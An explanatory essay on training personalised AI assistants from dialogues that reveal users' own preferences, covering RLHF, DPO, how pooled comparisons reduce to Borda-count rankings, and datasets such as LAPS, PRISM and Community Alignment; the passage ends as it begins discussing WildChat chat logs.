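# Training personalised conversational AI on dialogues that reveal users' own preferences

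## What preference-grounded dialogue is and what ordinary preference training leaves out

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, neural networks that write one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Companies train them partly on human judgments about which of two replies is better, and usually merge many people's judgments into a single standard of quality. Personalisation aims to produce a reply that suits the person who asked. To train for that, a developer has to find out what individuals want, and conversation is an obvious source because people say a lot about what they want when they ask for help.

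Preference-grounded dialogue is conversation that contains preferences the speaker really holds, together with a record of which speaker holds them. Suppose an invented user, Mara, dislikes coriander. She asks an assistant for a weeknight curry, gets a recipe with coriander, and asks for another without it. She has stated a preference of her own, and if the service stores the exchange under her account, it can connect that preference with her later requests. The record can identify her by a random number instead of her name, as long as her other conversations carry the same number.

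### Played, simulated and anonymous preferences

Much of the data used for personalisation falls short of this definition. With an assigned persona, someone writes a description of a character and a crowd worker or a model plays the part. Joko (2026) points out in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* that PersonaChat, a well-known collection of small talk, relies on such descriptions. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) describes a more elaborate case, ALOE, which contains more than 3,000 conversations. Each is anchored to a profile (demographics, lifestyle, interests) and a personality (empathy, say, or reliability), with notes at every turn on what the conversation has revealed so far. This design is useful because the researcher knows the right answer and can check whether a model inferred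 it. But the character has no preferences beyond the description. A worker playing Mara would avoid coriander because the description says so, and nobody could learn from the dialogue whether she minds it less in a salsa, or how many bad recipes she puts up with before she complains.

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation in place of the worker. This is cheap and the supply is endless, but Joko seems right to object that such conversations do not represent anybody's actual preferences. They record a model's guess at what a person like Mara would type.

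Anonymous ratings reflect real people's preferences, but the dataset keeps only the request, the preferred reply and the rejected reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, observe that developers almost always pool judgments from many annotators in this way. Who the annotator was affects the judgment, but the model is not given that information during training.

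### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training begins with a base model, which a developer makes by adjusting a network on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next token well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, stresses that such a model continues text and does not answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

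Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good replies and trains the model to reproduce the replies. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, seen as a rule for choosing replies (a policy), and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the good reply, given everything before it. Somebody has to write or choose that reply, and the formula has no place for a reply that is merely worse.

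People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an excellent one, a point that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make in explaining why developers went beyond instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. The instruction-tuned model produces two replies to the same request and a person marks the better one, which gives a preference pair: a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a single score, $r(x,y)$. An assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores with the choices:

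$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time; a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The developer fits the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. This loss falls as the score of the preferred reply, $y_w$, rises relative to that of the other reply, $y_l$.

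In the last step the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

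RLHF in this form is laborious, with several networks in play and constant sampling of new replies. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round most of it, which they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward, the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible reply, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy, as $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and the $Z(x)$ term is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss with nothing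 in it but the policy and the reference. For a given request, let $m(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a reply. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\, m(y_w) - \beta\, m(y_l)\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the preference pairs. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, $m$ is zero for both replies, and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Suppose training doubles the probability of the winning reply and halves that of the losing one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times \ln 4 = 0.14$ and the loss drops to 0.626. Each update raises the winner and lowers the loser, with most force on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

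DPO does not train a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. In the idealised setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so pooling preferences affects both in the same way.

Developers now usually treat preference training as one stage among several. The pipeline in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) runs instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or an explicit instruction was followed. No program can check whether Mara will like a recipe. That kind of taste is left to the preference stage, which Lambert describes as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Yet this stage may involve no new human judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open pipeline, takes its "RLHF" rewards from an existing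 public reward model and commissions no new labels. Nothing in the pipeline could be used to identify what each of the people whose choices shaped that reward model wanted.

### What one reward for everybody loses

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the request and the reply, but not on the person who will read the reply. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, illustrate the difficulty with a question about gene editing. One user wants efficacy figures and a frank account of the uncertainty, another wants a comparison with an eraser that corrects mistakes in a recipe, and the generic reply gives neither user what they want.

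A small calculation shows how pooling settles such a disagreement. Of 100 users, 60 slightly prefer a short answer, which they value at 1, and 40 strongly prefer a long one, which they value at 5. Each group values the other answer at 0. Each user picks the answer they value more.

| What the users receive | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer for all | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
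| Long answer for all | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Each user's own choice | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

The short answer wins the comparisons 60 to 40. A reward model that fits these data satisfies $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.6$, so it scores the short answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, even though the long answer would have given more than three times the average value.

The policy stage then widens the gap. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of a short answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 58, so a policy that began by giving each answer half the time would end by giving the short one in 98% of cases, even though only 60% of people prefer it. Mara gets the short recipes she wants because most people happen to want them too, but she could as easily be in the minority on another preference, such as coriander.

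The example assumes that people always pick what they value more. If each person instead chooses with some noise, following their own Bradley–Terry model, the vote count partly reflects how strongly people feel. The 60 with a weak preference then pick the long answer 27% of the time, the other 40 pick it about 99% of the time, and it wins by about 56 to 44. But this effect is limited. Raising the 40's value from 5 to 50 barely changes the count, because $\sigma$ is already almost flat at 5 and people who pick the long answer 99% of the time can't pick it much more often.

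Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse the general case, using "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. In their example, a college-advice chatbot has mostly well-off customers. When asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, most say no. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which seriously harms the minority while sparing the majority only a small nuisance.

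Their main theorem identifies the rule by which Bradley–Terry training resolves such conflicts. With unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score, training ranks replies by their Borda count, after a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of a reply $a$ in a set $A$ is its average rate of winning:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b).$$

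With two replies, this is simple majority rule. With more, the ranking can depend on which other replies are in the pool. In the example of 100 users who always pick what they value more, we can add a third reply, longer still, which everyone likes less than the long one but which the 40 prefer to the short one. The short reply beats each of the others 60% of the time. The long reply wins 40% of the time against the short one and 100% against the third, an average of 70%. The learned reward now ranks the long reply first, although no user's preferences have changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness: adding near-copies of a reply, which language models readily produce, can shift the learned rewards.

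Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling recovers the ranking by average value if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every reply. This condition describes random noise quite well, but not tastes for coriander, where the deviations are concentrated in particular dishes and particular people. When the condition fails, no method given only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has. Guan and colleagues describe current practice as aiming at the expected value of personal preferences across users. That practice may average people's choices, but an average of choices can differ from an average of what the choices are worth to them.

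Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on the helpfulness half in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. They also trained a variant that predicts a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. This variant attributed 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation to the replies themselves on the separate halves, but only 0.53 on the mixture, so the conflict was detectable even though the data did not record which instruction each rater had received. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism on real judgments, but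 because the hidden context was the rating instruction, it leaves open how much of the effect comes from personal taste.

Gölz and colleagues say that RLHF, by pooling users' preferences, in effect fits its reward to a "mythical" user. They measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the best average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the trained policy delivers. Let $\eta$ stand for how reliably people choose the option they value more, where value is scaled from 0 to 1. If each user contributes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least roughly $\eta/2$. For RLHF the worst case is at least roughly $\eta$, and it can grow exponentially in $\eta$ or without limit when the policy must also stay near its reference policy. These bounds describe the worst possible population of users, so they don't estimate the loss in an ordinary product,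 but they do show that RLHF isn't guaranteed to please people even on average.

One can defend the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that it favors replies with broad acceptance over replies that divide people. When everyone must share a single answer, such a compromise may be what one wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), however, predicts that averaging will erase rare but important preferences. I think the defence is sound for shared answers but weak for private ones, since nobody else has to eat Mara's curry and her answer doesn't need to be a compromise.

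Theory also shows the benefit of recording which preferences come from the same person. If a population is indifferent between short and long answers and picks at random, one anonymous comparison per person gives a 50–50 split. The split is the same if half the people strongly want short answers and half strongly want long ones. Asking each person about two different requests, and keeping their two answers together, distinguishes these populations. Each person's answers agree in the divided population, but only half the time in the indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues survey formal versions of this result, which show that under fairly mild conditions two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of user types, while one is not.

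### Joko's proposal

In a thesis that Radboud University in the Netherlands scheduled for defence in July 2026, Joko suggests that a method for collecting personal conversations could help address this gap. It could complement the usual training of language models by supplying "authentic preference-grounded data" for alignment.

The suggestion is a one-sentence proposal. Joko collected dialogues (the LAPS dataset), trained a model to extract preferences from them, and put those preferences in the prompt of a language model that made recommendations. Joko did not run RLHF on the dialogues. The thesis discusses that kind of reinforcement learning as future work, for the narrower purpose of teaching a system when to retrieve a stored personal fact and how to use it.

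The training methods above cannot use these dialogues directly. Both the reward model and DPO need ranked pairs of replies, and Mara's remark about coriander shows what she wants but does not rank two replies. Someone has to construct the pair, for instance by ranking a better curry above the one she rejected, and she might not agree with the ranking. The hidden-context result supports the proposal's premise that pooled comparisons lack some information, but it does not show that conversations contain enough of that information to train on.

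### A general model, an adaptive model or a model for each user

"Training on users' own preferences" can refer to three different aims, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

A developer may only want a better general model. Real conversations show what people ask for, what they forget to mention and what annoys them, and a model trained on them might learn to ask about dislikes before suggesting dinner. Every user still gets the same policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The developer can discard the record of who said what, and training pools the conflicting preferences of different users.

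An adaptive model is also a single model, but it receives information about the user along with the request, so the policy becomes $\pi(y \mid x, u)$. If $u$ includes a line about Mara avoiding coriander, she gets a curry without it, and a new user with a different line gets a different curry. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls such models steerable. Training must teach the general skill of using a description, so that the model can serve people who contributed nothing to the training data. But the model needs a description to use, and standard RLHF data contain none.

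The most ambitious aim is to train a separate model, $\pi_u$, for each user, usually by adding a small set of user-specific parameters to a shared base model. Mara would not have to describe herself, since training would have stored her habits in her own parameters. But a few dozen remarks about dinner provide little data for training. Xie and colleagues observe that one person's interactions are often too few for meaningful learning, and that developers therefore also use data from groups of users with similar tastes.

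Xie and colleagues write the reward for personal alignment as $r(x,y,u)$, where the third argument, $u$, is the user. In the example of the 100 users, taking the user into account raises the average value from 2.0, the most that any single answer could give, to 2.6. Estimating this reward from real people's data is harder than defining it, and depends first on getting people to say what they want.

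## Collecting dialogues from people who state their own preferences

Before collecting dialogues, a researcher has to decide who will take part, whether they will speak as themselves, whether they will return for more conversations, and what to record. Each decision limits what a model can learn from the dialogues.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are easy to find in large numbers, but many hurry. Trained volunteers take more care, but there are never many of them. Whether participants resemble the people who will use the assistant also matters. Quotas for age, sex and country help, but they can't replace records of individuals. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between chatbot replies that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country,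 and country explained little of the variation.

Participants who speak for somebody else recreate the problem of assigned personas. In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built a dataset about tone by having a language model write 15,727 conversations in which a user keeps asking for a message to sound more casual or more formal. They labelled pairs of replies from the standpoint of five invented personas, among them "Task-First" and "Calm & Careful". Three human annotators checked a sample and agreed closely about its quality. This check can confirm that the tone changes where the labels mark a change, but the preferences in the data don't belong to real people.

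Repeated sessions matter because a single conversation can't show whether a preference lasts. Mara's remark about coriander can be used to train an assistant's memory only if she returns to plan another meal.

A recorded statement such as "no coriander" applies to many future recipes, but doesn't show how strongly the person feels or which exceptions they would allow. A rating or a choice between two replies captures a reaction to something concrete, but usually not the reason for it. Demographic details let researchers check who is missing from the sample.

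### Interviews between two people

*Coached Conversational Preference Elicitation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2019) presents CCPE-M, a dataset of 502 conversations about films, collected at Google. The conversations used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person plays the machine. The wizard typed questions, software read them aloud in the voice of a digital assistant, and a crowd worker answered into a microphone. The wizard followed a loose script, asking what sort of films the worker liked, then for a film they had enjoyed and why, then for one they had disliked and why.

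The wizards deliberately asked open questions, because workers who are offered a list of genres choose from the list, and the data then reflect the catalogue more than the person. When workers used their own words, they named an actor or director in only a third of the conversations, although film databases feature such names prominently. They talked more about story, characters and acting. The median interview lasted 3 minutes and 36 seconds, and the average interview contained about 18 preferences, most of them about particular films.

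Some workers still gave very short answers, and some wizards suggested an answer or volunteered their own tastes. Radlinski and colleagues therefore recorded who first mentioned each film or quality, so that anyone using the data can separate what people brought up themselves from what the wizard suggested. They also marked the preferences by hand, which evidently took judgement about where a preference begins and ends in someone's speech. When two of them annotated the same conversations, 58% of the annotations matched exactly, and in another 17% one had marked part of the phrase that the other marked.

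Bernard and Balog (2023) had more trouble recruiting people for *MG-ShopDial*, a dataset of conversations between a shopper and a shop assistant, both played by people with a checklist of things to do. Crowd workers left the chat when an answer took too long, wrote replies too short to use, or chatted about something else. The researchers instead recruited 21 volunteers from their own social and professional circles, who produced 64 conversations averaging 34 utterances. Of the 17 volunteers who answered a survey, 16 had a master's degree or a doctorate.

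Only some of the preferences in MG-ShopDial were the shoppers' own, although Joko and others describe them as genuine. Some scenarios left the shopper free to choose, for example, a book in any genre, while others specified the product in detail, such as red running shoes in size 7 made from recycled material. A volunteer given the shoe scenario may have revealed a real dislike of a particular sole, but the researchers had chosen the colour.

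### One worker, two roles: how LAPS works

Joko, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Personal LAPS*, tried to collect conversations of this quality from crowd workers. They first paired two workers, but too many dropped out. When one worker wrote both sides, rephrasing ready-made replies for the assistant, the dialogues all came out alike. When a language model drafted the assistant's replies for workers to rewrite, workers often left the drafts unchanged. The final method, LAPS (LLM-Augmented Personalized Self-Dialogue), still has one worker write both sides, but the language model gives advice instead of drafting replies.

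Suppose Mara is the worker and has to plan a dinner. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first reads the conversation so far and decides what the assistant should do next. The options, called dialogue acts, are greeting, asking about preferences, recommending, following up and saying goodbye. The model moves from asking to recommending only when the user has revealed a relevant preference and the assistant has learned the reason for it. In the first session, the assistant asks about must-haves, then should-haves, then could-haves. Later sessions cover only the could-haves, because the system has stored the rest.

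The same model then writes a short piece of guidance. Its prompt contains the conversation, the chosen act and any stored preferences, followed by a fixed series of steps: find the user's last message, explain its intent, pick the preference to ask about next, and advise the human assistant in a few words. Mara might see a suggestion to ask whether the user avoids any ingredients. She writes the question herself, switches to the user's chat box, and answers it as herself. To make a recommendation, she looks up a real recipe and posts the link. She then gives her opinion of it as the user and, as the assistant, asks for the reason, since a reason is more likely to be useful next time.

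After the session, another model, GPT-4, lists the preferences it finds under categories such as allergy, cuisine and diet. Mara confirms or corrects each entry and checks that none is missing. This step was worthwhile because 4.5% of the preferences that GPT-4 extracted were wrong. The confirmed entries are stored, and the guidance model can read them during her next two sessions, in which she plans a breakfast and then a lunch. In the film sessions, workers first chose something to watch with family, with friends or alone, then another film with the same director or actor, and then one to watch in different company.

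The resulting dataset has 1,406 conversations, 979 about recipes and 427 about films, with 11,215 confirmed preferences, or about eight per conversation. Workers repeated sessions less often than the design suggests. Grouping the conversations by worker and subject gives 686 sets, of which 297 (43%) have a single session and 331 have all three.

### Is LAPS faster, and are its dialogues any good?

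The abstract of the LAPS paper states that the method speeds up data collection, and Joko's 2026 thesis says it does so significantly, but neither gives a timed comparison. The only duration in the paper is about 65 minutes for three sessions, for which workers were paid £14. That is roughly 22 minutes for a conversation of 14 utterances. In MG-ShopDial, two volunteers produced 34 utterances in at most 17 minutes, so each wrote about one utterance a minute, compared with 0.6 for a LAPS worker. This comparison is partly unfair to LAPS, because its 22 minutes include finding links and checking the extracted preferences. The demonstrated advantage of LAPS is that researchers don't have to bring two people together at the same time or train anyone to be the assistant, but it is unknown whether the method also saves working time.

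The third column of the table shows diversity, measured as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct in samples of equal length. The last column shows quality, measured as an average score for naturalness, understandability and coherence from UniEval, an automatic rater.

| Dialogues | Who wrote them | Distinct two-word sequences | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPS, recipes | One guided worker | 0.650 | 0.872 |
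| LAPS, films | One guided worker | 0.666 | 0.880 |
| MG-ShopDial | Two volunteers | 0.653 | 0.720 |
| CCPE-M | A worker and a wizard | 0.571 | 0.704 |
| Synthetic, recipes | GPT-4 in both roles | 0.597 | – |
| Synthetic, films | GPT-4 in both roles | 0.559 | – |
| PersonaChatGen | A model with assigned personas | 0.523 | 0.839 |

LAPS dialogues match the volunteers' in word variety and exceed GPT-4's. GPT-4 scores slightly higher for recipes on one of the other diversity measures, so the advantage of LAPS over synthetic text is solid but not uniform. All of these measures count words, so they would not reveal a collection in which everyone asked for quick vegetarian pasta in different words.

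The quality scores need more caution. Joko and colleagues acknowledge that automatic raters tend to favour machine-written text, and PersonaChatGen gets the highest marks for naturalness. CCPE-M consists of transcribed speech with the hesitations and false starts deliberately kept, so its low naturalness score reflects the raters' bias more than the quality of the dialogue. LAPS scores high on coherence because the person who asks each question also knows the answer. This is also the method's main weakness, since real users misunderstand questions and real assistants guess wrong. The guidance model restores a little of this, because it does not know Mara's tastes in advance, but clarifying exchanges will still be rarer than in a real conversation when one person plays both parts.

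### PRISM: a survey, then rated conversations

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to compare what people say they want with how the same people react to real replies. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly match each country's census for age, sex and ethnicity.

Participants first completed a survey in which they described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI system in their own words, and used a slider to rate the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. These answers are their stated preferences. Most people rated accuracy, fluency and helpfulness very highly, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their own values, with ratings spread widely around an average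 of 54.

Each participant then normally held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four language models from a pool of 21 each answered the opening message in about 50 words. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two replies per turn for the participant to rate. In all, 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 replies. Kirk and colleagues call these scores contextual preferences because they depend on the subject and the replies available.

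A slider can record how strongly someone feels, which a single vote leaves out. But slider ratings are noisier, because people find it harder to give a number than to make a choice, and two people who feel the same way may give different scores, such as 70 and 85.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two sets of ratings agreed strongly with each other, except on safety, but only weakly with what the same people had said in the survey. Kirk and colleagues mention the topic, the models and the design of the task as possible causes, so the mismatch may not mean that people don't know what they want. The ratings after the conversations also bunched near 100, which limited how strongly they could correlate with the survey answers. Still, the finding shows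 that a developer shouldn't treat survey answers as a substitute for reactions to actual replies. Somebody who claims to value short replies may well prefer a longer one when they see both.

PRISM also contains good evidence that the disagreement is personal. People who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still had different preferences, so differences in topic do not fully explain the disagreement. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the cases in which it appeared.

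### Community Alignment: making the replies differ

A person's choice between replies reveals their preferences only if the replies differ in a way they care about. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, the user's choice can't show which kind they prefer.

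Their 15,000-person survey, run by the polling firm YouGov, measured how often this happens. Participants saw everyday requests with replies that the researchers had picked to express opposite values on two dimensions from a long-running international study: traditional versus secular, and an emphasis on security ("survival") versus self-expression. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, a range that matched only 41% of the participants. Only 15% of sets of four replies drawn from one model in the usual way included a traditional answer.

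Simple arithmetic shows why drawing more replies is a slow cure. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one among four is

$$1 - (1-p)^4,$$

which comes to 15% when $p$ is 4%. To reach 60% with the same model, one would need 23 draws, and no participant wants to read 23 replies. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write the replies together, with an instruction to produce four responses "that represent diverse values". Each reply then makes another of the same kind less likely, which is why they call the method negatively correlated sampling. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, although the instruction did not mention tradition.

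Zhang and colleagues tested whether the change matters for training. In place of participants, a GPT-4o judge picked whichever reply better expressed a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its picks. In one test, they used DPO to teach a small model traditional values. When the candidate replies were independent draws from one model, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 49% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 56% with PRISM's own replies, which come from 21 different models, and 81% with negatively correlated replies. The researchers used the same judge for both the training labels and the final comparison to isolate the effect of the candidates. The experiment involved no human preferences, and it does not show that replies written to differ in values will also differ in length, tone or ingredients. Zhang and colleagues concede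 that their positive result covers only the two dimensions they tested.

They used the method to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons, written by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India rather than by the 15,000 survey participants. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each one, an annotator picked a favourite from four replies. Annotators began with prepared requests and then wrote their own, for two to four turns each time. The instructions told them to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which is unusual for paid labelling, where workers commonly follow a rubric. They explained their choice in 44% of cases. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests, so the dataset shows where people disagree about the same replies.

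The sample was not representative, despite careful recruitment. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the people checking the explanations had to be able to read them. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. They also offer a subset of 2,215 people that is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

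### What statements and choices each leave out

| Dataset | Statements of preference | Choices between replies | Typical amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPE-M | Spoken answers about films | None | 18 preferences per interview |
| MG-ShopDial | Partly dictated by the scenario | None | 34 utterances per conversation |
| LAPS | Confirmed by the worker | None | 8 preferences per session |
| PRISM | General survey answers | Scores for two to four replies | 19 comparisons per person |
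| Community Alignment | Explanations for 44% of choices | One favourite out of four | 67 comparisons per person |

LAPS has no ranked replies because the worker writes only one assistant message at each turn and never sees an alternative. The closest thing to a ranked pair is a recommendation that Mara turns down, followed by one she accepts. But between the two she explains what was wrong with the first, so the replies answer different requests and don't form a valid preference pair. She also wrote both replies herself, and is unlikely to have proposed a recipe she was sure to hate.

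PRISM has the opposite gap. A participant's 19 comparisons cover religion, recipes and immigration, and only about six, the opening turns, compare replies from different models. The rest compare two replies from the same model, and their scores are closer together. A person who prefers one answer about abortion might like its politics, its tact or its final question, and a handful of further choices on other subjects won't show which. Later papers have fitted reward models to both PRISM and Community Alignment, and the number of choices per person matters in that work.

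A dataset that served both needs would link a stated preference to later choices that test it. For example, Mara says in her first session that she dislikes coriander, and confirms the entry. Two weeks later she asks for a curry and sees two recipes that differ only in coriander. In another session she sees two salsas that differ in the same way. If she rejects the curry with coriander but chooses the salsa with it, the record contains a preference, its limit and a valid preference pair for each request. The researcher would also need to know whether she raised the subject herself, as in CCPE-M, and how strongly she felt about each choice. The researcher should repeat a few pairs after some weeks, because a person's inconsistency on identical pairs limits how well any model can predict their choices. Some requests should also be the same for everybody, since otherwise it is hard to tell whether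 an unusual choice reflects the person's taste or the request.

None of the five datasets has all of this, but the parts exist separately. A LAPS session could include a choice between two recommendations without much redesign.

### 10,000 comparisons: 1,000 people or 50?

A researcher with a limited data budget has to choose between recruiting many people and collecting many comparisons from each. For example, a budget for 10,000 comparisons could cover 1,000 people who make 10 each or 50 people who make 200 each.

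Take a population in which half the people like short answers and half like long ones, and everybody picks the kind they like 80% of the time. With $N$ people and $n$ comparisons each, the standard error of the estimated average preference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation between people (0.09 in this example) and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise in a single choice (0.16). Adding people shrinks both terms, but collecting more comparisons from the same people shrinks only the noise term.

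| | 1,000 people, 10 each | 50 people, 200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for the population average | ±2 points | ±8 points |
| Chance of missing a taste that 2% of people have | Practically none | 36% |
| Chance of misjudging one person on one of ten tastes | 20% | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that each person's comparisons divide evenly among ten separate tastes, such as length, tone and spiciness, and that the researcher infers each taste from the majority of the choices about it. With ten comparisons, each taste gets only one, and because one choice in five is a slip, the researcher has a 20% chance of getting that taste wrong. If all ten comparisons were about length, the error would fall to 2%, but the researcher would learn nothing about the person's other tastes.

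So the wide dataset is better for training a general model and for learning what kinds of people there are. It can also help train an adaptive model, which needs examples of many kinds of people. It can't be used to train a separate model for each contributor, or to measure how much a long history would improve one. The deep dataset can be used for both, and to check whether people are consistent. But any conclusions about users in general would be based on 50 people, and more than a third of such samples would include nobody with the rare taste.

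A simulation by Kirk and colleagues supports recruiting a broad range of participants. Random groups of 10 to 100 participants chose a favourite model for everyone, and smaller groups more often chose one that the wider population liked less. When the group was 100 white Americans, the American sample as a whole was slightly happier with the choice than when the group was a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

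A mixed plan is often sensible. Collecting 10 comparisons each from 800 people and 100 each from another 20 gives the same total of 10,000 comparisons. Community Alignment ended up with a somewhat similar mix without planning it, as its median annotator completed 26 conversations and its busiest completed 249. It is hard to find people who will stay for the larger sets. At PRISM's pace, 200 comparisons would take up to 12 hours. Joko and colleagues noticed that workers who completed all three sessions tended to be more engaged, and such patient people may also like longer answers than others do.

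## Finding preference signals in ordinary chat logs

People already return to chatbot companies' services, ask for what they need and object when they don't get it, so the companies don't need to recruit volunteers. Researchers elsewhere rely heavily on *WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered anyone who let them publish the conversations free access to two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. The first full release contains about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, is larger.

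Users in ordinary chat logs have their own preferences rather than assigned ones, but nobody asked what they were, so a researcher has to look for evidence of them in passing remarks. The most useful remarks are follow-up feedback, messages in which a user corrects, refines, praises or rejects the previous reply. For example, a user might answer a recipe with "the same without coriander, please".

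### From a log to a labelled complaint

Researchers first group conversations by user. WildChat has no accounts, so they group by IP address and assume that each address belongs to one person.

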